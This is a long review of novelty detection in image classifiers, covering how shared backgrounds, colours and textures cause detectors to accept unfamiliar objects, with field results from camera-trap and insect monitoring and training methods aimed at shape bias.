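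In a second experiment, networks learned to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where about 83% of the people with grey hair were men. The novel pictures showed bald men, so this experiment did include an object of sorts. The detector accepted 71.3% of these pictures as familiar, compared with 13.9% of the unrelated pictures, and the networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair.

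### How a background alone can produce high confidence

Ming and colleagues explained these failures with a simple model. Each picture has core features, which belong to the bird, and background features. Both follow bell curves whose centres depend on the class. Suppose a novel picture has core features that don't point towards either class, so they cancel out of the calculation. If the classes are equally common, the probability of "waterbird" is

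1 / (1 + e^(−2βb))

where b is the strength of the background signal and β depends on how much the classifier relies on it. If β is 1, a background with b = 2.3 gives a probability of 0.99. A stronger background gives a higher probability, so for any level of confidence below 1, some novel input reaches it.

They also proved that collecting pictures from several environments may not solve the problem, even when the link between background and label differs from one environment to the next. If the background has at least as many dimensions as there are environments, then under mild conditions some combination of background features can still predict the label equally well in all of them. A classifier can use that combination and appear not to depend on the environment.

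The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not how often they occur. An ordinary photograph of a lake may not have a strong enough background signal. The theorem also wasn't written to address fur, and Ming and colleagues listed "fur patterns" among the core features, along with beaks and claws. The same algebra would apply to a classifier that relied on fur if b stood for the strength of the fur signal, but their experiments didn't test this.

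### Later tests with shared backgrounds

In the original experiments, the Mahalanobis score, which measures distances in the representation, improved on MSP much less when the background was familiar. At r = 0.7, it accepted 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, while MSP accepted 47.5%. For the familiar land and water scenes, it accepted 69.4% and MSP accepted 74.7%.

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) repeated the Waterbirds test with 11 existing detectors and a pretrained ResNet-50. When bird and background were strongly correlated, MSP accepted 87.9% of the novel scenes and the Mahalanobis score accepted 49.2%. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training pictures accepted 4.8%. The representation therefore contained enough information to separate empty scenes from scenes with birds.

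They also compared correlations of 50% and 90%. Detection was generally worse at 90%, as in the earlier study, and it worsened most with scores based on the network's outputs. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds usually made detection worse too, especially with scores based on the representation. This may explain why distances worked better here than in the 2022 experiments.

Zohrabi and colleagues also built a test with real unfamiliar animals. It has 26 kinds of animal photographed against eight types of background. In each trial the researchers held out two kinds of animal, which appeared in much the same surroundings as the known ones. The nearest-neighbour detector, which had almost solved the Waterbirds test, accepted 79.9% of the held-out animals, and MSP accepted 83.8%. Evidently, a detector that rejects empty lakes may still accept an unfamiliar animal beside a lake. But the researchers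 didn't vary the backgrounds in this test, so the animals' resemblance to one another could account for many of the misses.

### Red ink, black ink and the "Invisible Gorilla Effect"

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that certain novel objects were easier to detect when they looked more like the known class. If a shared cue hides a novel object, this resemblance should make the object harder to detect.

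Researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs with a doctor's ink or a colour chart near the lesion. Lesions are reddish brown, so red ink resembles them more than black ink does. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. When they grouped black, green and purple ink together, the gap was smaller. The AUROC was about 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for the other colours.

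The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many of them did not notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the game.

The collection contained only 22 photographs with red ink alone. The researchers trained 25 networks and found a consistent difference between ink colours, but they tested all the networks on the same few photographs. The red marks in those photographs might have been larger, or easier to detect for some other reason.

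Two further experiments address this problem. In one, the researchers changed only the colour of the charts, which were much more numerous, and kept their texture the same. The effects on the AUROC were small. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered it from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961.

The other experiment changed the region that the network had learned to use. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They then added squares, each covering 1% of the picture. Changing the squares from bright to dark lowered the AUROC by an average of 6.3%. When they trained new networks on X-rays with darkened hearts, the pattern reversed, and changing the squares from dark to bright lowered the AUROC by 4.3%. This is the best evidence that the effect depends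 on what the network has learned, since the squares were the same in both cases.

The effect occurs mainly in detectors that use the classifier's internal representation. Across 40 detectors, the average gap between similar and dissimilar colours on the skin photographs was 7.1 points for these detectors and 1.5 points for those based on the classifier's confidence. MSP, a confidence-based detector, scored about 0.70 for red ink and 0.69 for the other colours. The effect also depends on the layer used, and in some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink.

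Anthony and colleagues suggested that the gap arises because the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to features that vary a lot among known pictures. A very different colour that mainly changes those features can therefore count for less than a slightly different one.

They found moderate support for this explanation. Directions in which known pictures varied more also tended to separate the artefact colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47, and removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because the nearest-neighbour detector doesn't normally rescale features by their variance and still had a similar gap, with an AUROC of about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other colours.

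### Why resemblance can help or hurt

The ink appears next to a lesion, whereas the rabbit in the furry-animal example replaces the cat. This difference may explain why resemblance helps in one case and hurts in the other.

Suppose a detector uses a single feature that measures how much of the picture is reddish. For ordinary photographs of lesions, this feature averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented values).

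| Picture | Feature value | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesion | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lesion with black ink | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lesion with red ink | 1.6 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar red growth in place of the lesion | 1.0 | 0 |

The detector catches the red ink because it adds to the lesion's usual response. It misses the black ink because the feature doesn't respond to black, so the response is still the usual one for a lesion. It misses the unfamiliar growth because the growth produces the same response as a lesion, just as the rabbit with a cat's fur produces the same response as a cat.

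The division between covariate and semantic shift doesn't capture this distinction. Anthony and colleagues classed ink on pills and metal nuts as a semantic shift because the ink was a new type of defect, but those pictures also showed a familiar object with something added. None of their tests replaced the known object with an unfamiliar one, so their results don't contradict the furry-animal example. They do show that resemblance to a known class doesn't always make novelty harder to detect.

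The effect also has limits, since colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the picture were easy to detect whatever their colour. The metal-nut test is weak evidence because it had only eight pictures of each ink colour, and the two colours were almost equally far from the colour of the metal.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

A detector that relies on superficial cues can also make the opposite mistake and flag a familiar object because its appearance has changed. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, compared ten existing detectors on 12 pairs of image collections. Each pair showed the same kinds of object in two styles, such as photographs of German streets and street scenes from a video game. Unlike the detectors discussed so far, most of these learned from unlabelled pictures of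 familiar objects, without a classification task.

The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.726 to 0.832 in the original style and from 0.576 to 0.639 in the new style. One detector's AUROC for finding tumours in brain scans fell from 0.986 to 0.437, which is worse than guessing. Only the original scans showed the skull, so the detector may have learned to treat it as part of a normal picture.

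The brain scans came from different sources and probably differed in other ways too. In a more controlled test, the researchers themselves altered photographs of industrial products, for example by changing the colour of the background behind a hazelnut. One detector's AUROC for finding defects fell from 0.980 to 0.482.

Changing the background had much less effect on Waterbirds, where the detectors learned mostly from landbirds on land and had to flag waterbirds as novel. Moving both types of bird from land to water lowered the AUROC of the ten existing detectors by between 0.6 and 8.8 points. Several had been close to guessing even on land, so their scores had little room to fall. The best of the ten fell only from 0.810 to 0.793.

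The fall in AUROC shows that the new style made familiar and novel objects harder to tell apart. These figures don't directly count false alarms, because each test set contained familiar and novel pictures in the same style. A detector could rank the pictures perfectly and still flag every familiar one if its threshold came from the old style.

### Changing an object's colour, shape or size

*Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Deecke, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) changed one property of an object at a time. It used photographs of a robot arm holding simple objects, labelled with each object's colour, shape and size. The known object was a small red cone, and the novel objects were a blue cone, a red cube and a large red cone.

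All the detectors started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet. One then trained only on red cones. Another trained on red cones and on auxiliary pictures of other objects, as examples of what wasn't normal. These included white, green and brown objects, but none of the test's novel objects. A third used the same auxiliary pictures, with a penalty that kept its weights close to their pretrained values. The table gives the AUROC for each.

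| Change to the red cone | Red cones only | With auxiliary pictures | With auxiliary pictures and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue instead of red | 0.117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cube instead of cone | 0.123 | 0.581 | 0.986 |
| Large instead of small | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.881 |

The figures far below 0.5 mean the detector usually ranked the novel object as more familiar than the red cone it had trained on.

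The red cube is the closest match to the rabbit, since it has the known object's colour but a different shape. With auxiliary pictures alone, the detector identified every blue cone but did little better than chance on red cubes. Keeping the pretrained weights almost solved the problem, so the network's original features must have contained useful information about shape. However, showing that the shared colour made the detector miss red cubes would have required testing red and blue cubes separately.

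In another experiment, Deecke and colleagues treated cones as known and cubes as novel, whatever their colour. The known pictures at first contained only red cones, and the researchers then added other colours one by one. The detector now had to accept a blue cone as known, whereas in the earlier experiment it had to flag one as novel. Training only on red cones gives a detector no information about whether the user wants blue cones accepted or flagged. Pretrained features were especially helpful when the known pictures contained few colours.

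### The missing experiment on texture

None of these experiments changes texture on its own and measures the effect on detection. The table shows what each one did change.

| Experiment | Changed in training | Changed in the test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, birds | How well the background predicts the bird | Whether the familiar background is present |
| Anthony and colleagues, skin | Nothing | Colour of the ink or chart |
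| Anthony and colleagues, X-rays | Brightness of the heart | Brightness of the added square |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Nothing | Background, scanner or other aspects of style |
| Deecke and colleagues | Number of colours, in one experiment | Colour, shape or size |

Some of the style changes, such as a different scanner, may also have altered texture. Anthony and colleagues deliberately kept texture the same when they recoloured the charts. Park and colleagues blended textures into photographs and controlled how well texture predicted the label, but they measured which class the network chose and didn't test novelty detection.

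A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could train one network on pictures in which each animal has its own fur, and another on pictures in which the same furs are assigned to animals at random. They could then show both networks a rabbit with a cat's usual fur and the same rabbit with another known animal's fur, keeping its shape, pose and background the same. If texture is responsible, the first network should accept the rabbit as a cat much more readily when it has a cat's fur. The second network should treat both rabbits alike and flag them as unfamiliar more often than the first does. If the second network accepts as many rabbits as the first, the misses must come from something else that rabbits and cats have in common.

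## Field data: unfamiliar species in wildlife and insect monitoring

The problem in the furry-animal example also occurs in species monitoring. Ecologists leave camera traps in remote places for months to photograph whatever moves in front of them, and a classifier names the animals from a fixed list. Sooner or later, an animal that isn't on the list walks past. If the classifier confidently gives it a familiar name, the record is stored among thousands of correct ones, and nobody has a reason to check the photo.

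The risk is greatest with insects. More than 80% of insect species have no scientific name, according to *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025). Insect monitoring also involves extremely similar species, many species with few pictures, and field pictures that differ from the training pictures (*Insect Identification in the Wild*, 2024).

Field studies measure how often detectors fail on real unfamiliar animals. They can't replace the missing experiment on texture, because they can't change an animal's coat while keeping its body the same.

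### Africa's Big Five

*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that recognise only buffalo, elephants, lions, leopards and rhinos. These animals can endanger people, crops and livestock, and some devices use a classifier to recognise them and a buzzer or firecrackers to drive them away. Such a device has to ignore every other species.

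The researchers cropped camera-trap pictures to the animals and ran the crops through four pretrained networks, whose weights they kept fixed. They then trained a small classifier on the features from each network. The novel set had 5,000 pictures each of cheetahs, giraffes, impalas, wildebeest, hippos and zebras. The table gives the average accuracy over the five known species and the AUROC of two detectors, MSP and GROOD. GROOD uses both the classifier's outputs and distances in the representation.

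| Source of the features | Accuracy on known species | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet (camera-trap pictures) | 35.9% | 0.523 | 0.544 |
| MegaClassifier (camera-trap pictures) | 76.1% | 0.556 | 0.597 |
| BioCLIP (animals, plants and fungi) | 75.0% | 0.635 | 0.693 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 84.9% | 0.744 | 0.824 |

With SpeciesNet features, MSP was barely better than guessing. However, this classifier hardly recognised the known animals either, and named only 8.4% of lions correctly. This may be because the researchers had to convert SpeciesNet's weights to another software format and could not guarantee that the conversion was stable. The complete SpeciesNet system was right 93.7% of the time when Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, ran it on pictures from Serengeti sites in its training data.

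The ImageNet features provide a fairer test. With them, the classifier correctly named more than 90% of the elephants, buffalo, lions and leopards, though only 52.9% of the rhinos. MSP's AUROC was still only 0.744. (The paper's text gives 0.751, for the energy score, as the highest AUROC, but its results include 0.824 for GROOD.) Even these AUROCs may be too high, because the network had already learned from ImageNet's pictures of most of the "novel" species (cheetahs, zebras, hippos and impalas).

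To count individual mistakes, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated known from novel animals. At that threshold, MSP accepted 28.2% of the novel animals as known. It also rejected many known animals. Adding the detector reduced the share of elephants that the system accepted and named correctly from 90.4% to 64.5%, and the share of rhinos from 52.9% to 15.6%.

### Spots, body shapes and habitats

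Muthivhi and colleagues chose the six novel species because each could be confused with a known one. The patterns on cheetahs and giraffes can look like a leopard's in some lighting. Wildebeest, impalas and hippos can resemble buffalo, lions and rhinos, respectively, in body shape. Zebras often live in the same places as elephants, so the backgrounds of their images may match.

Separate error rates for these species could help to distinguish the cues. Giraffes would be especially informative because their bodies are nothing like a leopard's, whereas cheetahs have a cat's body as well as spots. If the classifier confidently labelled giraffes as leopards, body shape could hardly be the reason.

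The paper reports only pooled results for the six novel species, which could hide large differences between them. Each species contributed the same number of pictures, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the six species' AUROCs. An average of 0.744 could mean that the detector did no better than chance on cheetahs and giraffes, at 0.5, and scored 0.866 on each of the other four, which would suggest that shared patterns cause the misses. It could also mean that the detector scored a perfect 1.0 on cheetahs and giraffes and only 0.616 on the rest, which would suggest that shared patterns aren't the cause.

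Of the five known species, leopards had the fewest pictures, 6,487 compared with 54,453 for elephants, yet the classifier using ImageNet features recognised them best. Adding the MSP threshold lowered their accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.6%, so the classifier was nearly always confident about them. Their distinctive coat is a plausible explanation. If so, a cheetah could look somewhat less like a leopard to the classifier and still pass the threshold, but the researchers did not report how often this happened.

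### A larger test with African and Swedish animals

Some of the same researchers got much better results a few months later in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025). They trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups of animals relevant to Sweden. Both classifiers used features from BioCLIP 2, a newer version of BioCLIP. The novel animals included zebras, giraffes, baboons and many kinds of antelope. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.931 with the African classifier and 0.912 with the Swedish one.

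The test was easier in several ways. The researchers removed very dark and very bright pictures and kept only those with a single animal. Some of the known classes were also broad, such as "canine" and "felidae" (the cat family). Above all, BioCLIP 2 had probably already learned to recognise the novel animals. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to classify over 800,000 species. The results are therefore weak evidence about undiscovered species.

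Rejecting unfamiliar animals again meant that fewer familiar ones were identified correctly. With the African classifier, MSP rejected 93.5% of the unfamiliar animals, but the share of buffalo identified correctly fell from 86.4% to 58.3%.

The best detector also depended on the region. PostMax, which adjusts the logits according to the size of the representation, had the highest AUROC with the African classifier (0.942) but reached only 0.806 with the Swedish one. NNGuide, which uses the nearest training pictures, scored 0.929 with the African classifier and 0.978 with the Swedish one. Someone setting up cameras in a third region couldn't tell from these results which method to choose.

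This study doesn't separate pattern from body shape either. Its text gives cheetahs, hippos and wildebeest as examples of novel animals that resemble known ones, but its list of classes has hippos and wildebeest among the known animals and doesn't include cheetahs.

### Rare species among many familiar moths

About three quarters of the pictures in the African test showed novel animals. Such animals are usually much rarer in the field, which lowers average precision but not AUROC. Open-Insect, a benchmark for insect monitoring, includes a test in which detection looks much better by one of these measures than by the other.

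*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the Central American part of Open-Insect. The benchmark divides the unknown insects into local species, species from elsewhere, and insects that aren't moths. Another test uses pictures from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The first three detectors in the table use an ordinary classifier that named 93.7% of the known species correctly. The last two also learned from auxiliary species, as examples of insects outside the known classes.

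| Detector | AUROC, local species | AUROC, non-moths | AUROC, Barro Colorado | Average precision, Barro Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | 0.795 | 0.955 | 0.848 | 3.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.880 | 0.974 | 0.909 | 5.9% |
| FDBD | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 19.0% |
| Extended | 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.955 | 34.4% |
| CUBE | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.961 | 38.8% |

All five detectors were better at detecting non-moths than unknown local species. This agrees with the "familiarity trap" that Lang and colleagues found in birds and insects. Tan and colleagues note that unknown local species may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones, and any of these similarities could cause the misses.

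In the Barro Colorado test, average precision was very low even where AUROC was above 0.9, probably because novel species are rare in this test. One detector that Tan and colleagues tried had an AUROC of 0.780 but an average precision of only 2.2%. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of novel pictures, so that share is probably no more than about 2%.

Suppose an entomologist has 10,000 pictures, ten of which show unknown species. A detector flags eight of those ten, along with 2% of the pictures of known species, which is about 200. The entomologist then has to look through about 208 pictures to find the eight that show unknown species.

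### Asking vision-language models about rare insects

A general vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, and it can output "I don't know". Chiranjeevi and colleagues tested whether 12 such models, all since superseded, would do so when appropriate. Their benchmark has 237 pictures of about 100 rare or poorly known insects, which field researchers photographed mainly in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama. Another 200 pictures, from iNaturalist, show 100 known species. The rare insects are "novel" in the sense that a model has probably had few or no labelled pictures of them to learn from. Some may be new to science, but the researchers did not try to find out.

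The researchers prompted each model to give the order, family, genus and species of each insect, with "Unknown" for any level at which it wasn't confident. They then measured how often each model attempted a species name for a known insect and how often it correctly gave none for a novel one.

| Model | Attempted a species name for known insects | Correctly held back on novel insects |
|---|---|---|
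| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

The three models with the highest scores on novel insects almost never named a species. Answering "Unknown" to every picture would probably give the same 87.8%, so their scores are not evidence that they could recognise novel insects. GPT-4.1 named species more often, but it also gave an overly specific answer for about 45% of the novel insects. The first column doesn't measure whether the species names were correct. They rarely were, and no model's F1 score for them, which combines precision and recall, was above 3%.

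An entomologist reviewed about 20 pictures for which a model had given a more specific name than the entomologist could. In one case, the model identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis* because of its straw-yellow colour, resting posture and faint stripes, which many unrelated moths share. That species lives more than 1,000 kilometres further north, and the entomologist thought the moth might belong to an undescribed species.

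The model's explanation mixes colour, pattern and posture, so it doesn't single out texture. It also may not describe the features the model used, since other explanations mentioned a coiled tongue or hearing organs that weren't visible in the picture.

### Scout and the animals it doesn't send

Vision-language models are too large to run on most camera traps, and sending every picture to one over a mobile network uses a lot of energy. Rastikerdar and colleagues designed Scout to send only the pictures that need it:

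1. A small classifier on the camera starts with a short list of species, ten in the main test. For each picture, it also computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the animal is to be outside that list.
2. If the score is below 0.5, Scout keeps the small classifier's answer. Otherwise it sends the picture to GPT-5, which names the animal.
3. If the species is new to Scout, it downloads photographs of that species from iNaturalist and pastes the animals onto empty backgrounds from the same camera. It then retrains the small classifier with these pictures and sends the new version to the camera.

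The researchers replayed pictures from 30 camera locations in the order the cameras took them. The table shows accuracy on species outside the initial ten.

| Region | Scout | Every picture sent to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serengeti, Tanzania | 55.5% | 65.1% |
| Nkhotakota, Malawi | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| New Hampshire, United States | 53.7% | 56.5% |

Scout used 59% to 71% less energy on the camera than sending everything. Six other systems in the comparison kept their original list of species, so they had no label for these animals and scored zero on them.

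The figures combine flagging errors with naming errors. GPT-5 gave the wrong name for 35% to 44% of these pictures even when it received all of them, so naming caused more errors than flagging did. But if the small classifier mistakes a new species for a familiar one, GPT-5 never receives the picture, and Scout records the familiar name and doesn't learn the new species. The camera therefore still needs novelty detection, even with the vision-language model.

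In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered appeared 20 times on average, while those it missed appeared three times. Repeated appearances help because the small classifier needs to flag only one of them. Suppose it flags each picture of a new species with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. Its chance of flagging the species at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, after three appearances, and 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, after 20.

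Those chances aren't independent if the classifier accepts the animal because of its fur. Its fur is the same in every picture, so 20 appearances might produce 20 misses. Rastikerdar and colleagues did not examine which features of the missed species misled the classifier.

### Known animals at new camera sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed in 2018 that classifiers do poorly at camera sites they were not trained on, and may rely on the backgrounds of their training sites (described in Fergus, 2026, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*). A camera trap stays in one place, so every picture of a species from that camera may show the same tree.

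The difficulty persists in large models. SpeciesNet, which did well at the Serengeti sites in Rastikerdar and colleagues' tests, was right only 69.2% of the time in Nkhotakota, a site that was not in its training data, although its labels included every species in the test. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2 on 546 camera traps, giving it a list of the species to expect at each one. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

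Training on more pictures from the same camera doesn't necessarily help. In Jeon and colleagues' detailed results for 20 cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% accuracy without further training. Simple fine-tuning on each camera's earlier pictures lowered that to 53.2% on later ones. The researchers attributed the drop to the small number of pictures of some species and to changes in the backgrounds and in which animals appeared. A more careful training method raised the average to 82.2%.

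All these tests used known species, but the results also matter for novelty detection, because a classifier that is less sure about familiar animals needs a lower confidence threshold, as in the Waterbirds experiments.

SpeciesNet gives a broader label when its confidence is low, which can leave many pictures for people to check. In Fergus's own test on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, it named a species in only 57% of them, and those names were right 93.6% of the time. For most of the other pictures, it gave a correct but vague label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. If a new species received one of these labels, an expert would have to find it among thousands of pictures of familiar animals.

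A classifier can be accurate at new sites. DeepFaune-SSA, a model for animals of sub-Saharan Africa, correctly named 90.1% of the animals in the same test. Its accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across savanna, desert and woodland, which suggests that it didn't depend on one type of background. The model first finds the animal and then classifies a crop around it, although the crop still includes some background.

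### Why field errors are hard to explain

DeepFaune-SSA's mistakes are the closest thing in these studies to a list of errors by species. It labelled 93 impalas as common duikers, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals and 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins. The aardvark error doesn't fit a texture shortcut well, because aardvarks have sparse hair and pangolins have scales, but both have a long snout, a rounded back and a thick tail.

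However, many of the model's errors occurred in infrared pictures taken at night. These have no natural colour and often little fine detail, so the classifier may have had only a rough outline to work with. Coat patterns could matter more in daylight. The animals were also all known species, and Fergus didn't test whether a detector would have flagged them.

To find out whether classifiers in the field miss a new species because its coat resembles a known animal's, researchers would need to report the errors for each new species separately, with the label it received and whether the picture was taken by day or at night. The Big Five pictures would be a good place to start. If giraffes were labelled as leopards much more often by day than at night, that would suggest their coats were the cause, especially if the backgrounds were similar.

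## Attempts to fix the problem by changing training or features

Errors in the field are hard to trace to one cause because fur, body shape, lighting and habitat vary together. Researchers can also change what a network learns and see whether it then misses fewer new animals. If detectors miss novel objects because training neglects shape, teaching the network more about each object should reduce the misses. Fewer misses would not prove that explanation, however, because a remedy can work for reasons unrelated to texture.

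### Adding a rotation task

Ahmed and Courville also trained their classifiers to predict how far a program had rotated a picture. In the usual form of this task, the angle is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Nobody has to label the pictures for this task, because the program sets the angle. A network that detects only fur should do poorly, since a patch of fur looks much the same when rotated, while the positions of the head and legs show the angle.

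The two tasks share every layer up to the representation, and each then has its own final layer. Training aims to reduce a combined loss:

combined loss = classification loss + λ × rotation loss

Ahmed and Courville chose λ, the weight of the rotation task, by checking accuracy on known classes, so no novel pictures influenced the choice. It was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for STL-10. In practice, they alternated between two updates, which kept the tasks learning at similar rates:

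1. Show the network upright pictures, and adjust the shared layers and the classification layer to reduce the classification loss.
2. Show it rotated pictures, and adjust the shared layers and the rotation layer to reduce the rotation loss.

The classification layer is trained only on unrotated pictures. If it also had to classify rotated ones, it would need features that stay the same at every angle, while the rotation layer needs features that change with the angle. The network might then learn two separate sets of features, and the rotation task would help the classifier little.

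The table gives the average results for MSP when one class at a time is held out.

| Collection | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, with rotation | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 40.2% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| STL-10 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| Hound breeds | 23.9% | 24.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Cars | 21.5% | 21.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
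| Snakes | 18.6% | 20.2% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| Spiders | 21.2% | 22.9% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Fungi | 42.6% | 44.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR-10, average precision rose for all ten held-out classes, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Half of the total gain came from cats (38.1% to 53.1%) and frogs (40.9% to 52.4%), while the four vehicle classes gained only 2.5 points on average. The large gain for frogs, which have no fur, suggests that the task did more than correct a reliance on fur.

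The task helped much less with similar classes. Almost all of the small gain on hounds came from the bloodhound, whose score rose from 16.4% to 24.2% but varied a lot between runs. The other 11 breeds gained 0.1 points on average, and five of them became harder to detect. The task probably helped less here because all hounds have the same parts in the same places, so a feature that distinguishes the top of a dog from the bottom doesn't help distinguish a beagle from a bloodhound.

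Ahmed and Courville also tried contrastive predictive coding, in which the network uses the upper patches of a picture to predict the features of the patches below. It has to pick out the right features from those of other patches in the same picture. Average precision rose by 0.3 to 2.9 points in all five ImageNet groups.

### Masking the centre of each picture

The rotation task also made the CIFAR-10 classifiers more accurate, and Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are often better at detecting new classes. The gain in detection might therefore come from better classification in general.

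Ahmed and Courville compared rotation with masking, another way of raising accuracy. They hid a square 16 pixels wide, placed at random near the centre of each 32-pixel training picture. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They thought this suggested that masking improves the test score while teaching the network less about the objects.

The half-point fall is about as large as the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that masking didn't help. Comparing the two methods doesn't rule out higher accuracy as the cause of the rotation result, because rotation raised accuracy by 0.8 points and masking by only 0.2.

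The researchers also didn't measure how much the rotation networks relied on texture. A network can sometimes predict the rotation angle from local evidence, such as the direction of the hairs in a coat or a shadow under the body, so success at the task doesn't prove that it has learned an animal's overall shape.

### Training networks to use shape

Geirhos and colleagues took a more direct approach, repainting the ImageNet pictures to make texture useless during training. This greatly raised the networks' shape bias but hardly improved their scores on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams.

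Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found a similar weakness with scenes whose contents form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures named the hidden shape 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It still grouped the hidden-shape pictures mainly by scene.

One training method imitates how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The training pictures start out blurred, low in contrast and nearly grey, and gradually become normal. To simulate weak contrast vision, a program splits each picture into wave patterns and deletes the faintest, deleting fewer as the simulated child gets older. In one version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

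On 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the method raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but was about four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The strongest reached 0.90, which is within the human range. When trained on ImageNet, the strongest version identified 36.2% of the hidden shapes.

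Contrast affected shape bias more than blur did. Networks trained with only the contrast changes had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for those trained with only the blur. Shuffling the stages of development lowered shape bias.

The networks also became more robust. At high levels of noise, blur or bad weather, the stronger version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. Under one standard adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to cause mistakes, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. But Lu and colleagues tested only how well the networks recognized known classes, so their results don't show whether the networks would flag an unfamiliar animal.

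### Why a preference for shape may not be enough

The linear example with cats and cars shows why shape bias and novelty detection need separate tests. A cat's logit of 5 can come mostly from fur, mostly from shape or equally from both. The table gives the classifier's answer and its probability for two strange animals with a cat's fur. One has a shape the classifier associates with cars, and the other has a shape halfway between a cat's and a car's.

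| Contributions to a cat's logit | Cat's fur, car's shape | Cat's fur, intermediate shape |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 from fur, 0.5 from shape | Cat, 0.982 | Cat, 0.989 |
| 2.5 from each | Tie, 0.500 | Cat, 0.924 |
| 0.5 from fur, 4.5 from shape | Car, 0.982 | Cat, 0.622 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier that relies on fur accepts both animals. The one that relies on shape accepts the first animal as a car but flags the second. Only the classifier that gives the two cues equal weight flags both animals.

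A strong preference for shape should therefore help with the rabbit in the original example, because its shape matches none of the known classes. It would not help with an animal that has the outline of one known class and the coat of another. The classifier would have to detect that the animal's shape and texture point to different classes.

### Guidance from a language model

Networks can also learn to prefer shape without changes to the pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two ways of using a frozen language model, whose weights don't change during training.

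In explicit guidance, the language model converts a description of each class into a list of numbers. An extra loss measures the squared difference between the similarity of two pictures' representations and the similarity of their classes' descriptions, averaged over every pair of pictures in a batch. If the descriptions of cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.8, but a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog have a similarity of 0.5, that pair contributes 0.09 to the average. Implicit guidance adds no extra loss and instead passes the picture's features through part of the language model before the final layer.

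Both methods shifted networks from texture towards shape, but this didn't always make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, the network with implicit guidance was less accurate than the ordinary one under weak adversarial attacks, but more accurate under strong ones. It was also slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 93.4% compared with 94.8%.

The effect on other shortcuts varied. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network recognised 12.5% of waterbirds on land backgrounds. Explicit guidance raised this to 18.2% and implicit guidance to 20.2%. In another test, each CIFAR-10 class had its own colour tint during training. Without reliable tints, the ordinary network's accuracy was 16.5% and that of the better of the two methods was 18.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

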